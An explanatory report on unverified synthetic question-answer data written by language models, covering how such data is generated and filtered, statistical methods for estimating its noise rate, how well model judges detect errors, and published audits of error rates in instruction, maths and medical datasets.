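# Unverified question-answer data written by language models: how often it is wrong and what the errors do to models trained on it

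## What unverified synthetic question-answer data is and how it is made

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, mostly from the web. They then train it on examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions with good answers, maths problems with worked solutions, and requests for code with code that runs. This second stage is called post-training. People used to write most of these examples, but that is slow and expensive, and few people can do it in hard subjects, so developers now often have a language model write both the questions and the answers.

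Such model-written text is synthetic data. It is unverified when nobody has confirmed that the answers are correct, whether by running a program, comparing them with trusted answers or having a person check them. An unverified dataset may be almost entirely right or half wrong, and a quick look through it often will not show which.

The model that writes the data is called the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. Usually the teacher is stronger and the aim is to move some of its ability into a smaller, cheaper model, which is called distillation. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the strongest teacher is not always the best choice, because its solutions can be too long or too intricate for a small student to learn from. The teacher and student can also be the same model.

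### One problem through the pipeline

van Duijn and colleagues draw the process as a loop. A model generates raw examples from a small amount of starting material, filters throw some of them out, a student trains on the rest, and the student may then write the next batch. An invented word problem shows where mistakes can get in.

The teacher needs seed material, which can be a few sample problems, a list of topics, or documents. In *NaturalReasoning*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 2.8 million questions by having a model grade web documents on how much reasoning they contained and using those with top marks as seeds. Suppose the seed is a solved exercise about a farmer with 9 cartons of 12 eggs and 4 loose eggs, 112 in all. If the web page gave the answer as 108, forgetting the loose eggs, the teacher would start with a wrong pattern to imitate.

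Next, the teacher is prompted for a new problem in the same style and writes: "A bakery packs rolls in bags of 12. It fills 17 bags and has 5 rolls left over. How many rolls did it bake?" This problem has no errors. If the teacher had left out the 17, the problem would have no answer, but a model asked to solve it might well produce a number anyway.

Then the teacher, or a second model, writes the answer. The correct working is 12 × 17 = 204 and 204 + 5 = 209. Suppose the teacher instead writes 12 × 17 = 194 and 194 + 5 = 199. Only the multiplication is wrong, and the answer is worded as confidently as a correct one would be.

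Filtering often does nothing about this. Yuan and colleagues removed near-duplicates by comparing the words in the questions, and removed questions that resembled those in popular tests (only 0.026% of the set). The bakery problem passes these filters because they check form and overlap. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) proposes stopping bad samples while the teacher is still writing them, and its rejection criteria also include logical inconsistency and arithmetic errors, as well as faulty formatting. Filters can also introduce errors. For example, a script that extracts the final answer may pick up the 5 instead of the 199.

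The training step can also spoil a good example. A length limit may cut off the end of a long solution, or a program that compares answers may treat "209 rolls" and "209" as different.

### Labels, reasoning traces and two ways to train

A student might learn from both the label and the reasoning trace in the bakery example. The label is the answer that training treats as correct whether or not it is, which here is 199. The reasoning trace is the written steps that lead to the label. Either can be wrong without the other. A teacher that wrote 12 × 17 = 194 and then 194 + 15 = 209 would have made two mistakes and still reached a correct label, so checking the final answer would not catch them.

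In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the student learns to reproduce the given answer token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a question x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers this quantity:

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the token the teacher wrote, given everything before it. van Duijn and colleagues show that distillation reduces to this formula when developers have only the teacher's text and not its internal probabilities, as is usual with a commercial model. The formula does not depend on whether the text is true, so training pushes the student towards the incorrect "194" after "12 × 17 =" just as it does towards the correct steps before and after it.

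Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores whole attempts. The student receives only the question and writes several attempts, called rollouts. A program compares each final answer with the label, or runs each piece of code against a test, and training makes the successful rollouts more likely. The teacher's trace is not used. If the label is 199, a rollout that ends in 209 gets no reward, while one that repeats the teacher's slip does. "Verifiable" means that a program can compare the answers, even if nobody has verified the label.

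Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on post-training, describes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as the stage that teaches format and basic instruction-following, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as a newer stage that raises performance where answers are checkable. Many questions don't suit RLVR because their answers are hard to check. In *NaturalReasoning*, about 82% of the questions come with a reference answer, but 51% of all questions have a reference answer of ten words or more. Roughly three in ten have a shorter answer, which simple matching has a better chance of checking correctly. Every question also has a full response from Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B, which SFT would use.

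### Kinds of check

Running code is the most mechanical check. For a programming question, developers run the answer against tests. For the bakery question, running 12*17+5 returns 209, which reveals the error. The check is only as reliable as the tests or the translation of the question into code. If the teacher also wrote the tests, a pass shows only that its answer agrees with its own tests.

Matching a trusted answer means comparing the label with one from, for example, an exam key. This suits data in which people wrote the questions and a model wrote only the solutions. In STaR, a method from 2022, a model writes out its reasoning on problems and is then trained on the attempts that reach the correct answer. Newly invented problems have no key, and not every "reference answer" is a trusted one. Yuan and colleagues had a model derive their reference answers from the source document where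 it could, so each answer depends on the document and the model's reading of it. They acknowledge that some noise may remain.

Human review can catch problems that the other two methods tend to miss, including questions that make no sense. For WANLI, a 2022 dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, a model generated difficult examples and people filtered and relabelled them. But human review brings back the labour that synthetic data was supposed to save.

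That leaves checks in which a model is the only checker, and there are several in common use:

- In a majority vote, the model answers the question many times and the most frequent answer becomes the label. The makers of OpenMathInstruct-2, a set of 14 million synthetic maths problems and solutions, selected solutions by majority vote on the final answer. If the model usually slips on 12 × 17, the majority will slip too.
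- An LLM judge is a model asked whether an answer is correct. Yuan and colleagues had one decide whether Llama's responses agreed with the reference answers, which cut a set of 12,349 examples to 7,646. A rejection there could mean a wrong response, a wrong reference or a wrong judge, so the 38% that disappeared is not an error rate.
- A blind second answer comes from a model that never learns what the first answer was. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, had a model write customer messages to fit an intended category. A second pass then received only the message and the options, and a row survived only if the two choices matched.

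Khan and Misri acknowledge that their filter cannot remove an error that both passes share. After the screening, a labeller from a different model family still disagreed with 3.5% of the labels on their test items. The other model-only checks have the same weakness, to varying degrees. They remove mistakes that a model makes occasionally, but leave those that it makes consistently or that two similar models both make.

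Data that has passed a sound program run, a comparison with a trusted answer or a competent human review is verified, at least in the respect that the check covered. Data straight from the teacher is unverified. Data that has passed only a model's check lies between the two. No program, trusted answer or person has confirmed it, but it is usually better than raw output, and sometimes filtering makes the data worth having. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) cites reading-comprehension work in which synthetic question-answer pairs could improve accuracy substantially when researchers filtered them "rather than used wholesale".

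The literature uses "verified" more loosely. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) counts a more capable model's judgment as verification, alongside known answers and executable checks. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), the model filters its own outputs. Readers should therefore check how a "verified" dataset was verified.

### Kinds of error

| Term | Meaning | Example |
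| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise rate | The share of examples in a dataset whose label is wrong | 80 wrong labels among 1,000 examples: 8% |
| Symmetric noise | Wrong labels spread evenly over the other possible answers | A mislabelled "billing" message is equally likely to say "delivery", "repairs" or "refunds" |
| Confusable-pair noise | Wrong labels that always name the answer most easily mistaken for the right one | Every mislabelled "billing" message says "refunds" |
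| Invalid question | A question with no determinate right answer, because it is contradictory, ambiguous, incomplete or unsolvable | "A bakery fills its bags and has 5 rolls left over. How many rolls did it bake?" |

Symmetric and confusable-pair noise mostly come from researchers, who add them to clean data to see how much noise a student model can tolerate. Khan and Misri added both kinds. For symmetric noise, they replaced a label with any of the other options at random. For confusable-pair noise, they always replaced a given label with the same wrong option, the one to which models trained on the clean data had assigned the most probability. They consider confusable-pair noise harder because the wrong rows agree with one another. A student can learn such a consistent error as if it were a rule.

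Real errors seem to lean in that direction. The outside labeller disagreed with Khan and Misri's data in 33 cases, and in 16 of them it chose the confusable partner. The sample is small and comes from one narrow task, but it fits the bakery example, where a teacher that gets 194 for 12 × 17 will put the same wrong number into every problem that needs the product. An experiment that uses only symmetric noise may therefore understate the harm from wrong labels.

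Invalid questions are hard to count in a noise rate. No label for them could be right, so it seems natural to count them as wrong, but an auditor who checks only the answers may never notice that the questions are invalid.

### How the practice spread

The current form of the practice dates from December 2022, when two papers used language models to write tens of thousands of instructions with answers. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) started from 175 human examples, and *Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) started from 15. Both filtered the results for repetition and format, but not for truth. Stanford's Alpaca followed in March 2023, using instructions from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the use of synthetic data as a growing trend since then.

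Reasoning traces, the long step-by-step solutions that some models write, came next. Lambert credits Tülu 3, a family of openly documented models, with introducing reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with scaling it up for reasoning. Developers then used traces from models that wrote them to train models that did not, and public collections such as OpenThoughts appeared. The developers of SmolLM3, a small open model, found few traces in certain subjects, so they generated more by prompting Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. More recently, researchers have built systems that also write their own problems, such as R-Zero, in which one copy of a model writes questions for another.

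Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Model Maps*, read the technical reports of 15 model families from 2023 to 2025 and traced by hand which models, datasets and websites had gone into each. They recorded 2,778 links. In the preparation of training data, one of the most common kinds of link was a model generating data, and OpenAI's GPT-4 series was a frequent source. Because they counted links rather than examples, their results don't show what share of training data is synthetic, let alone unverified. Companies with closed models also disclose much less about their data.

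Hong and colleagues found long chains, with sources up to nine steps away from the finished model. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, used an automated method and found chains of up to eight steps. When Hong and colleagues compared some of the resulting graphs with their own, they found many links attached to the wrong dataset or model. Much of the chains' length comes from reuse. According to *OpenDataArena* (2025), most new open datasets for post-training rework existing ones, and data written from scratch is scarce. The makers of OLMo 3, an open model, avoided direct use of Meta's Llama models because of the licence, but their fine-tuning data included prompts from a collection that drew on another, in which Llama 3.1 had rewritten the questions.

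Developers sometimes train a model on its predecessor's output deliberately, as OLMo 3's developers did with text from OLMo 2, and sometimes by accident. Hong and colleagues, citing Anthropic's documentation, report that the company unknowingly collected Claude 3 output from the web and trained an early version of Claude 4 on it. That output included invented material, which the early Claude 4 repeated.

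## Measuring what share of a dataset is wrong

The most dependable way to estimate a dataset's error rate is to have people check a random sample. A few hundred examples are usually enough to tell a mostly correct dataset from a bad one, but not to tell a 1% error rate from a 2% one. Language models can do some of the checking, but people still have to label some examples to measure how often the models are wrong.

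### What counts as an error

An example can fail in its question, answer, reasoning or format, and counting each of these gives a different error rate. Auditors should therefore decide which failures count as errors before they look at the data.

Checking a question-answer pair starts with the question, which may itself be flawed. *MathClean* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for cleaning synthetic maths data, sorts bad questions into four groups: badly worded, missing a condition, self-contradictory and unrealistic. In one unrealistic question, a child in a skipping contest completes 1.5 more skips than a friend. A confident answer is no evidence that a question is valid. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) changed a value or assumption in mechanics problems to make them physically impossible, then gave them to models without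 warning that problems could be flawed. Three recent models failed to reject the problem in 12 of 90 replies. Running code doesn't show that a question is valid either. *RePro* (2026) gives the example of a question that begins "A week has 8 days" and asks for the number of hours in a week, which a program can solve without raising an error.

Wrong answers are simpler to define. In Alpaca, one output correctly adds five numbers to get 34, divides by 5 and arrives at 6.4.

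Auditors who check reasoning must decide whether to count a step as wrong when it follows correctly from an earlier mistake. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a set of difficult maths solutions with a human verdict on every step, counts all such steps as wrong. An auditor who marked only the first mistake would report far fewer wrong steps in the same solutions. Checking the reasoning can also reveal errors that checking only the final answer would miss. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), Wang, Singh and colleagues had a panel of models check 1,920 solutions to competition problems. The panel reported about one defect per solution even where the final answer was right, though some of these reports are surely false alarms.

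Other examples fail because they don't suit the model being trained. In *DONKII*, a study of errors in instruction data, Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2024) found requests that a text-only model cannot carry out, such as naming the species of a bird in a picture.

A useful audit report gives a separate share for each kind of failure and states whether invalid questions count towards the noise rate. Finer categories are less reliable. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) found that raters agreed far more on whether an answer was right than on what kind of error it contained. For the main group of models, Cohen's kappa on the error category was only 0.057, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

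### Drawing and labelling the sample

Auditors should draw the sample from the dataset after all filtering and reformatting, with every example equally likely to be chosen. The first 200 rows are a poor sample because generated data is often ordered by topic or seed. If the dataset combines several sources, auditors can sample each one separately and weight each result by the source's size.

Two people then label each example independently. Ideally they solve the problem before they see the dataset's label, because a plausible wrong solution is easy to accept. Liang and colleagues let their annotators use computational tools and reference materials, and required them to be over 90% accurate. That may be enough to build a benchmark, but an auditor who is wrong 10% of the time can't measure a noise rate of 2%.

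When annotators disagree, they can discuss the example or a third person can decide. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had three annotators label alone and then discuss their labels. They chose this over a majority vote because even experts missed crucial details and changed their minds when someone pointed those details out. After the discussion, however, the researchers could no longer reliably estimate how often the annotators had agreed. Auditors can avoid this problem by saving the independent labels before the discussion starts. They should report how often those labels agree and what share of examples nobody could settle. Some disagreements are over what counts as an error. Weber-Genzel's annotators differed substantially on that in some cases, even though they had similar backgrounds.

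The same care applies to any answer key used in the audit, because experts sometimes find that the key is wrong. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports such cases in data on translating mathematics into formal language.

### From a count to an interval

Suppose the auditors find 113 of 200 examples correct. The share is 56.5%, but another 200 examples would have given a slightly different number. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the whole dataset. For a share p from n examples it is:

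(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

At 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With p = 0.565 and n = 200, the interval is centered at 0.564 with a half-width of 0.068, so the share correct is between about 50% and 63%, and the noise rate is between about 37% and 50%.

The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset, so 200 random examples estimate the error rate as precisely for 14 million problems as for 10,000. A larger sample narrows the interval considerably, though with diminishing returns. Finding 10 errors in 100 examples gives an interval of 5.5% to 17.4%, and finding 100 errors in 1,000 gives 8.3% to 12.0%.

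A sample with no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is r, the chance of drawing 100 correct examples in a row is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 3%. So an error-free sample of 100 shows, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3%. In general, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so showing that the rate is under 1% takes about 300 examples with no errors.

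These intervals account for random sampling error but not for auditors' mistakes. They are also too narrow if errors come in clusters, as they may when a teacher model writes fifty variants of one bad seed problem. One remedy is the bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on thousands of random redraws of the sample and uses the spread of the results to set the interval. If errors cluster by seed, each redraw should pick seeds at random and include all the sampled questions written from them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handled a similar problem this way, redrawing whole papers because the review comments on one paper were related.

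### Using an LLM judge and correcting for its mistakes

An LLM judge can read the whole dataset, but the share it flags is not the noise rate. It misses some wrong examples and flags some good ones. If it catches a share D of the wrong examples (the detection rate) and flags a share F of the good ones (the false-alarm rate), then:

flagged share = true rate × D + (1 − true rate) × F

Rearranging this gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that several recent papers apply to LLM judges:

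true rate = (flagged share − F) / (D − F)

Suppose a judge flags 12% of a dataset as wrong, and human checks show that it catches 70% of errors and also flags 5% of good examples. The estimated share of wrong examples is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or 10.8%. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, that is about 108 wrong ones. The judge flagged about 75 of these and about 45 good examples, so more than a third of its flags are false alarms.

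The uncorrected share happens to be close to the true one here because the judge flags about as many correct answers as it misses wrong ones. For this judge, the two shares would match exactly if 14.3% of the answers were wrong. The flagged share is too high when the true rate is lower than that, and too low when it is higher. If half the dataset were wrong, the judge would flag only 37.5% of it.

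D and F have to come from a calibration set, which is a set of examples that both people and the judge have labelled. One overall agreement figure is not enough. *ToolLoop* (2026), a method for generating tool-use data, checked its judge against people on 100 examples and found 94% agreement, which the paper describes as a sanity check. If 6% of those examples were bad, a judge that approved everything would have scored the same. One error the judge missed was a fractional number where the function needed an integer, which a simple program can catch.

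The calibration set is a sample, so it adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes this uncertainty. In the example above, with 10,000 judged examples and a calibration set of 100 wrong and 100 good ones, the paper's formula gives a noise rate of about 3% to 16%. A human audit that found 22 errors in 200 random examples would give a narrower interval, 7% to 16%, without a judge. The calibration set would also take more labelling than the audit, because finding 100 natural errors at a noise rate of 10.8% would mean labelling more than 900 examples.

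So a judge is often not worth using if the developer only wants a single noise rate. It makes more sense when it is very accurate, when a suitable calibration set already exists, or when the developer also wants to know which examples are bad. Lee and colleagues also show how to get a more precise estimate from the same number of calibration labels, by labelling more of whichever kind of example, good or bad, contributes most of the uncertainty. In this example, that means labelling about four good examples for every bad one, because a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate applies to nearly the whole dataset.

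Planting errors in good examples is a quick way to build a calibration set, but judges may catch planted errors more easily than natural ones. If the judge caught 45% of natural errors instead of 70%, the same 12% flagged would mean a noise rate of 17.5%.

Borrowing a calibration set from another dataset is risky too. The correction divides by D − F, so when a judge is barely better than chance, small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions. D − F was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, sharing a calibration between two models made the less accurate one look better, and the interval around the estimate excluded the true value. The same mistake could occur when comparing datasets from two teacher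 models, so it is safer to calibrate the judge on each dataset.

The correction also fails when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor transaction agents, describes such a batch and concludes that, without independent human data, a flag rate of 0% puts no bound on the true rate.

### Disagreement with a second model

Another approach takes less work because it needs no human labels. A second model answers the same questions, and the share of its answers that differ from the dataset's labels serves as an estimate of the error rate. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, reduce the work further by having the second model read the first model's answer instead of writing its own. On three standard tests, their signal identified wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did.

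An invented dataset of 1,000 questions shows what disagreement measures.

| Case | Questions | Do the answers differ? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both models right | 880 | No |
| Only the teacher wrong | 30 | Yes |
| Only the second model wrong | 40 | Yes |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 20 | Yes |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 30 | No |

The models disagree on 90 questions, or 9%, and the teacher is wrong on 80, or 8%. The two figures are close only because the 40 disagreements in which the teacher was right happen to roughly offset the 30 errors that the models share. If people checked all 90 disagreements, they would find 50 of the teacher's errors and report a noise rate of 5%. They would miss the other 30 because the models agree on them, so comparing the models' answers can't distinguish these errors from correct answers.

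Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on HELM, a public collection of model tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Multiple-choice questions exaggerate the effect somewhat because they offer few wrong options. Using better models may not reduce the overlap, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capability rises.

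Having the teacher check its own work is probably worse still. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured how often ten models judged that their own output met the criterion they had written it to meet. On medical material, the models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

The remedy is to check some of the agreements as well. In the example, people could review all 90 disagreements and a random 200 of the 910 agreements. They would expect to find six or seven errors among the 200, which scales up to about 30 across all 910 and brings the estimate back to 8%. Reviewing only the suspicious examples is a good way to clean data, but it doesn't measure the noise rate. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) uses this approach for cleaning, with LLM verdicts directing human relabelling of logic datasets.

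Unflagged examples can contain a large share of a dataset's errors even when few of them are wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used many models' results to flag suspicious benchmark labels. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. If a method with these error rates flagged 5% of a dataset, about two fifths of the bad labels would be among the unflagged items.

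### How well models find errors

Early results from ranking examples by how likely they were to be wrong were discouraging. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked examples by the probability a small model gave each output while training on it, expecting wrong outputs to be harder to learn. They scored each ranking by average precision, which is higher when the wrong examples come first. The best ranking scored 84% on planted errors, against 50% for a random order, and 55% on natural errors in Alpaca, against 45% for a random order.

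*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) introduced ReaLMistake, a benchmark of real mistakes in model responses. It includes only objective errors (those that annotators largely agree on), because otherwise a low score might reflect disagreement about the task.

In 2025 Liang and colleagues tested how well 16 language models could identify faulty questions in a set of 4,000, half of which were faulty. The best model reached about 77% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They also had these models and three specialised graders judge 2,000 answers, but accuracy on this test overstates how well the systems detected errors. On the easier problems, 80% of the answers were correct, so approving every answer would have scored 80%. Only three of the 19 systems scored higher. The best, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 82%, but its accuracy and F1 score together imply that it detected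 only 46% of the wrong answers.

Newer models do better on harder material. Hard2Verify contains natural mistakes that strong models made on open-ended competition problems. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang et al., August 2026) tested several models on it, using a score that balances catching wrong steps against accepting right ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 out of 100 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. Opus was usually right when it flagged a step, but it missed 37.5% of the wrong steps.

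Combining judges mostly helps by catching errors that a single judge misses. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, reached 82.3 after discussing their findings, at about a sixth of the cost of one pass by Opus. A majority vote did worse because the judges seldom marked exactly the same step. Combining models can help when they overlook different errors but not when they share a false belief, so these results are consistent with the poor results of voting on Colombian law.

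The table expresses some of these results in the terms used in the correction above. The rates in the first three rows are calculated from published scores. The last column shows the share of the material each judge would flag if 10% of it were wrong.

| Judge and material | Wrong ones caught | Good ones flagged | Flagged share at a true 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B, easier maths answers (Liang and colleagues) | 46% | 8% | 12% |
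| o1-preview, harder maths answers (Liang and colleagues) | 76% | 22% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, steps in competition maths (Wang and colleagues) | 63% | 10% | 15% |
| Panel of four open models, whole competition solutions (Wang and colleagues) | 97% | 33% | 39% |

The panel in the last row caught nearly every solution with a wrong answer, but its raw flagged share would be the most misleading of the four. Some of its "false alarms" may be real flaws in solutions that reached the correct answer, which is another reason to decide what counts as an error before measuring.

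When people have time to check only a few answers, how well a judge model ranks answers by likely error matters more than its verdict on each one. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had small open models score their own maths answers and flagged the 5% with the lowest scores. This caught between 8% and 31% of the errors. The lowest figures are partly due to the size of the review, since checking 5% of answers can catch at most about a tenth of the errors when half the answers are wrong. But for Gemma 3 12B on school maths, where only 6% of answers were wrong, a perfect ranking would have caught 82% of the errors and the judge's ranking caught 26%. A detector that used the model's internal activations caught 49%, but it needed labelled examples for training and got worse whenever they moved it to a different maths dataset and set-up.

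### Reading the noise rate from a trained model

Sometimes a developer takes over a model that has already trained on the doubtful data. A model that trains long enough memorises its wrong labels and predicts them as confidently as the right ones, so its predictions no longer give obvious signs of error. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With 58% of the labels wrong, the trained model disagreed with only 1.9% of them.

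Their label-swap audit, released in November 2026, looks at gradients instead. An example's gradient is the list of changes to the model's parameters that would make its label more probable. Memorising a label shrinks these changes but largely preserves their pattern, meaning which parameters would change most. The audit works as follows:

1. For each example, compute the gradient and keep only the relative size of each change.
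2. Average these patterns over all the examples with the same label, to get a typical pattern for each class.
3. Find the other class whose typical pattern is closest to the example's own, and recompute the example's pattern as if it had that label.
4. Flag the example if it fits the new class better than it fitted its original one.

The audit estimates the noise rate as the share of examples it flags. It requires no correct labels, second model or further training, and takes 14 to 27 seconds for 5,000 images.

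According to Li and colleagues, the share of labels an audit flags equals the true error rate multiplied by the share of wrong labels it catches, divided by the share of its flags that are correct. In one set of human labels, 39.4% were wrong. The audit caught 72% of these, and 97% of its flags were correct, so it flagged about 29% of the labels. Across the CIFAR-10 tests with the same type of model, the share flagged was between 54% and 96% of the true error rate, and at least 93% of the flags were correct. The share flagged using a fully trained image model is therefore best treated as a minimum for the true error rate.

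Confusable-pair noise lowered the label-swap audit's estimates, but they were still useful. The audit estimated 17.9% when the true rate was 20.1%, and 26.7% on a harder set when the true rate was 39.9%. Removing the flagged images and retraining raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy image settings, by 11.6 points on average. A developer with enough compute for four more training runs may prefer confident learning, an older method that compares each label with predictions from models that never trained on it. In the 11 settings where Li and colleagues compared the two methods, confident learning's estimates averaged 93% of the true rate, against 74% for the label-swap audit, though more of its flags were wrong.

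The audit is much less accurate on text. Li and colleagues trained three language models to classify news articles, film reviews and pairs of sentences, with about 40% of the labels wrong. Once the models had memorised the labels, the audit's estimates were mostly between 1% and 12%. Its estimates for three of the four datasets had been 40% to 47% after a single pass through the data, so a developer who keeps an early copy of the model can get a far better estimate. But early estimates can also be too high. One for food photographs from the web was 36% when the true share was 19%, because the model had not yet learned many of the correct labels.

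The method also needs a fixed set of classes with enough examples in each, about 50 in the tests with 100 classes. It suits a dataset of customer messages sorted by intent, but not worked maths solutions or free-form answers, which have no classes to swap. Measuring the noise rate in those still requires a human audit of a random sample.

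## Error rates that audits have found

Published error rates for model-written data range from about 2% to nearly 50%. The lowest rate is for a model that only had to list the instructions in a text it was given. The highest rates are from 2022, when weaker models made up the tasks as well as the answers. Most of the audits are small, many of the auditors checked their own data, and almost no two audits counted errors the same way.

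### The first instruction datasets

For Self-Instruct, OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples to go with them. Wang and colleagues drew 200 instructions at random, with one example of each, and one of the authors judged every part:

- 92% of the instructions described a valid task.
- 79% of the inputs suited the instruction.
- 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable.
- 54% of the examples passed on all three counts.

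Of the 200 examples, 46% had some fault, with a 95% interval of roughly 39% to 53%. About eight of the 200 had an acceptable output despite a faulty instruction or input.

When GPT-3 had to invent inputs for a task about spotting grammatical errors, it usually wrote sentences without errors. Wang and colleagues therefore had it choose the label first in classification tasks and then write an input to fit. This makes the labels more varied, but if the input doesn't fit the label, the example is mislabeled.

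Unnatural Instructions came from a later OpenAI model, text-davinci-002. Honovich and colleagues examined 200 random examples and found 113 correct. Of the other 87, 44 had a faulty question (9 had an incomprehensible instruction and 35 had an input that did not match the instruction), and 43 (21.5% of the sample) had a wrong output.

In one of these faulty examples, the task is to identify which country each clue refers to, given a list of countries with their capitals and some clues. The input has no list, only the clue that a capital city lies on two continents. The output is "Istanbul, Turkey". Honovich and colleagues marked the example as incorrect because the list is missing, but argue that it is still informative because Istanbul does lie in both Europe and Asia. They do not mention a second error, that Turkey's capital is Ankara, not Istanbul.

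The 200 examples came from a core set of 68,478. A model then reworded the instructions, keeping the original inputs and outputs, which expanded the dataset to 240,670 examples. A wrong output in the core set therefore appears about three and a half times in the full dataset, on average.

Most of the gap between the wrong-output rates reported for Unnatural Instructions (21.5%) and Self-Instruct (42%) comes from how the errors were counted. Unnatural Instructions put each faulty example in a single category, while Self-Instruct judged the output even when the question was already faulty. Among examples with a usable instruction and input, 28% of the outputs in Unnatural Instructions were wrong, and the share in Self-Instruct must be between 24% and 32%.

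### Maths problems

Later audits concentrate on maths, where answers are easier to compare. In *SPARQ*, Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 2 27B write new problems with solutions, based on existing problems. A smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, attempted each problem 16 times, and the problem's solve rate was the share of attempts that matched the intended answer. The researchers then had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer about 1,000 of the problems, and called a problem-solution pair valid if Gemini's answer matched the intended one. Pairs with lower solve rates were valid less often.

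In one invalid pair, Gemma had to find a quadratic polynomial with real coefficients, a root at −2i and a constant term of 5. It correctly derived x² + 4, but then added 5 "to get a constant term of 5" and answered x² + 9, which has the wrong constant term and no longer has the required root. The question is valid, since (5/4)x² + 5 meets every condition, so only the label is wrong.

In another pair, a majority vote of the smaller model's attempts would have confirmed a wrong answer. The task is to find the smallest possible degree of g in the equation 2x²f′(x) − 3xg(x) = h′(x), where f, g and h are polynomials and h has degree 6. Gemma answered 4. The correct answer is 0, because the term with f can supply the required degree alone, so g can be a constant. The smaller model also answered 4 in 9 of its 16 attempts.

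*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that human inspection found wrong labels on about 15% of open-rs, a set of 7,000 problems compiled from other maths datasets. It does not give a sample size. Almost all of the easy-looking questions that were marked "Hard" and had no worked solution had wrong labels, and the researchers suggest that this is why models had found them hard to learn. Because open-rs mixes several sources, the 15% is not the error rate of any one teacher.

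*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger audit, of 38,272 problems from OpenMathReasoning, an Nvidia collection of web forum problems with solutions written by models. The audit removed 4,471 problems, or 11.7%. The noise rate was much lower, because only 154 of the removed problems, or 0.4% of those audited, had a wrong or missing answer. Another 987 were incomplete questions, and the two groups together make up 3.0% of the problems audited. The remaining 3,330 were removed for other reasons. The audit drew four rollouts per problem, so errors that the model also makes may remain.

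Incomplete questions are often easy to recognise. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a manual review of a few hundred maths problems from existing training sets. The rejected problems included "Which number is greater than 0.7" and "Which of the following numbers is equal to 33 million?", both without any numbers to choose from. These were probably multiple-choice questions that lost their options during reformatting.

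### Medicine, law and questions about documents

The most thorough audit in medicine examined MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to compute clinical risk scores from patient notes. To create the labels, GPT-3.5 matched notes to scores, GPT-4 extracted the values, and scripts did the arithmetic. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels are wrong or cannot be computed from the note. Some notes did not suit the score, GPT-4 misread or invented some values, and some scripts departed from the published scoring rules.

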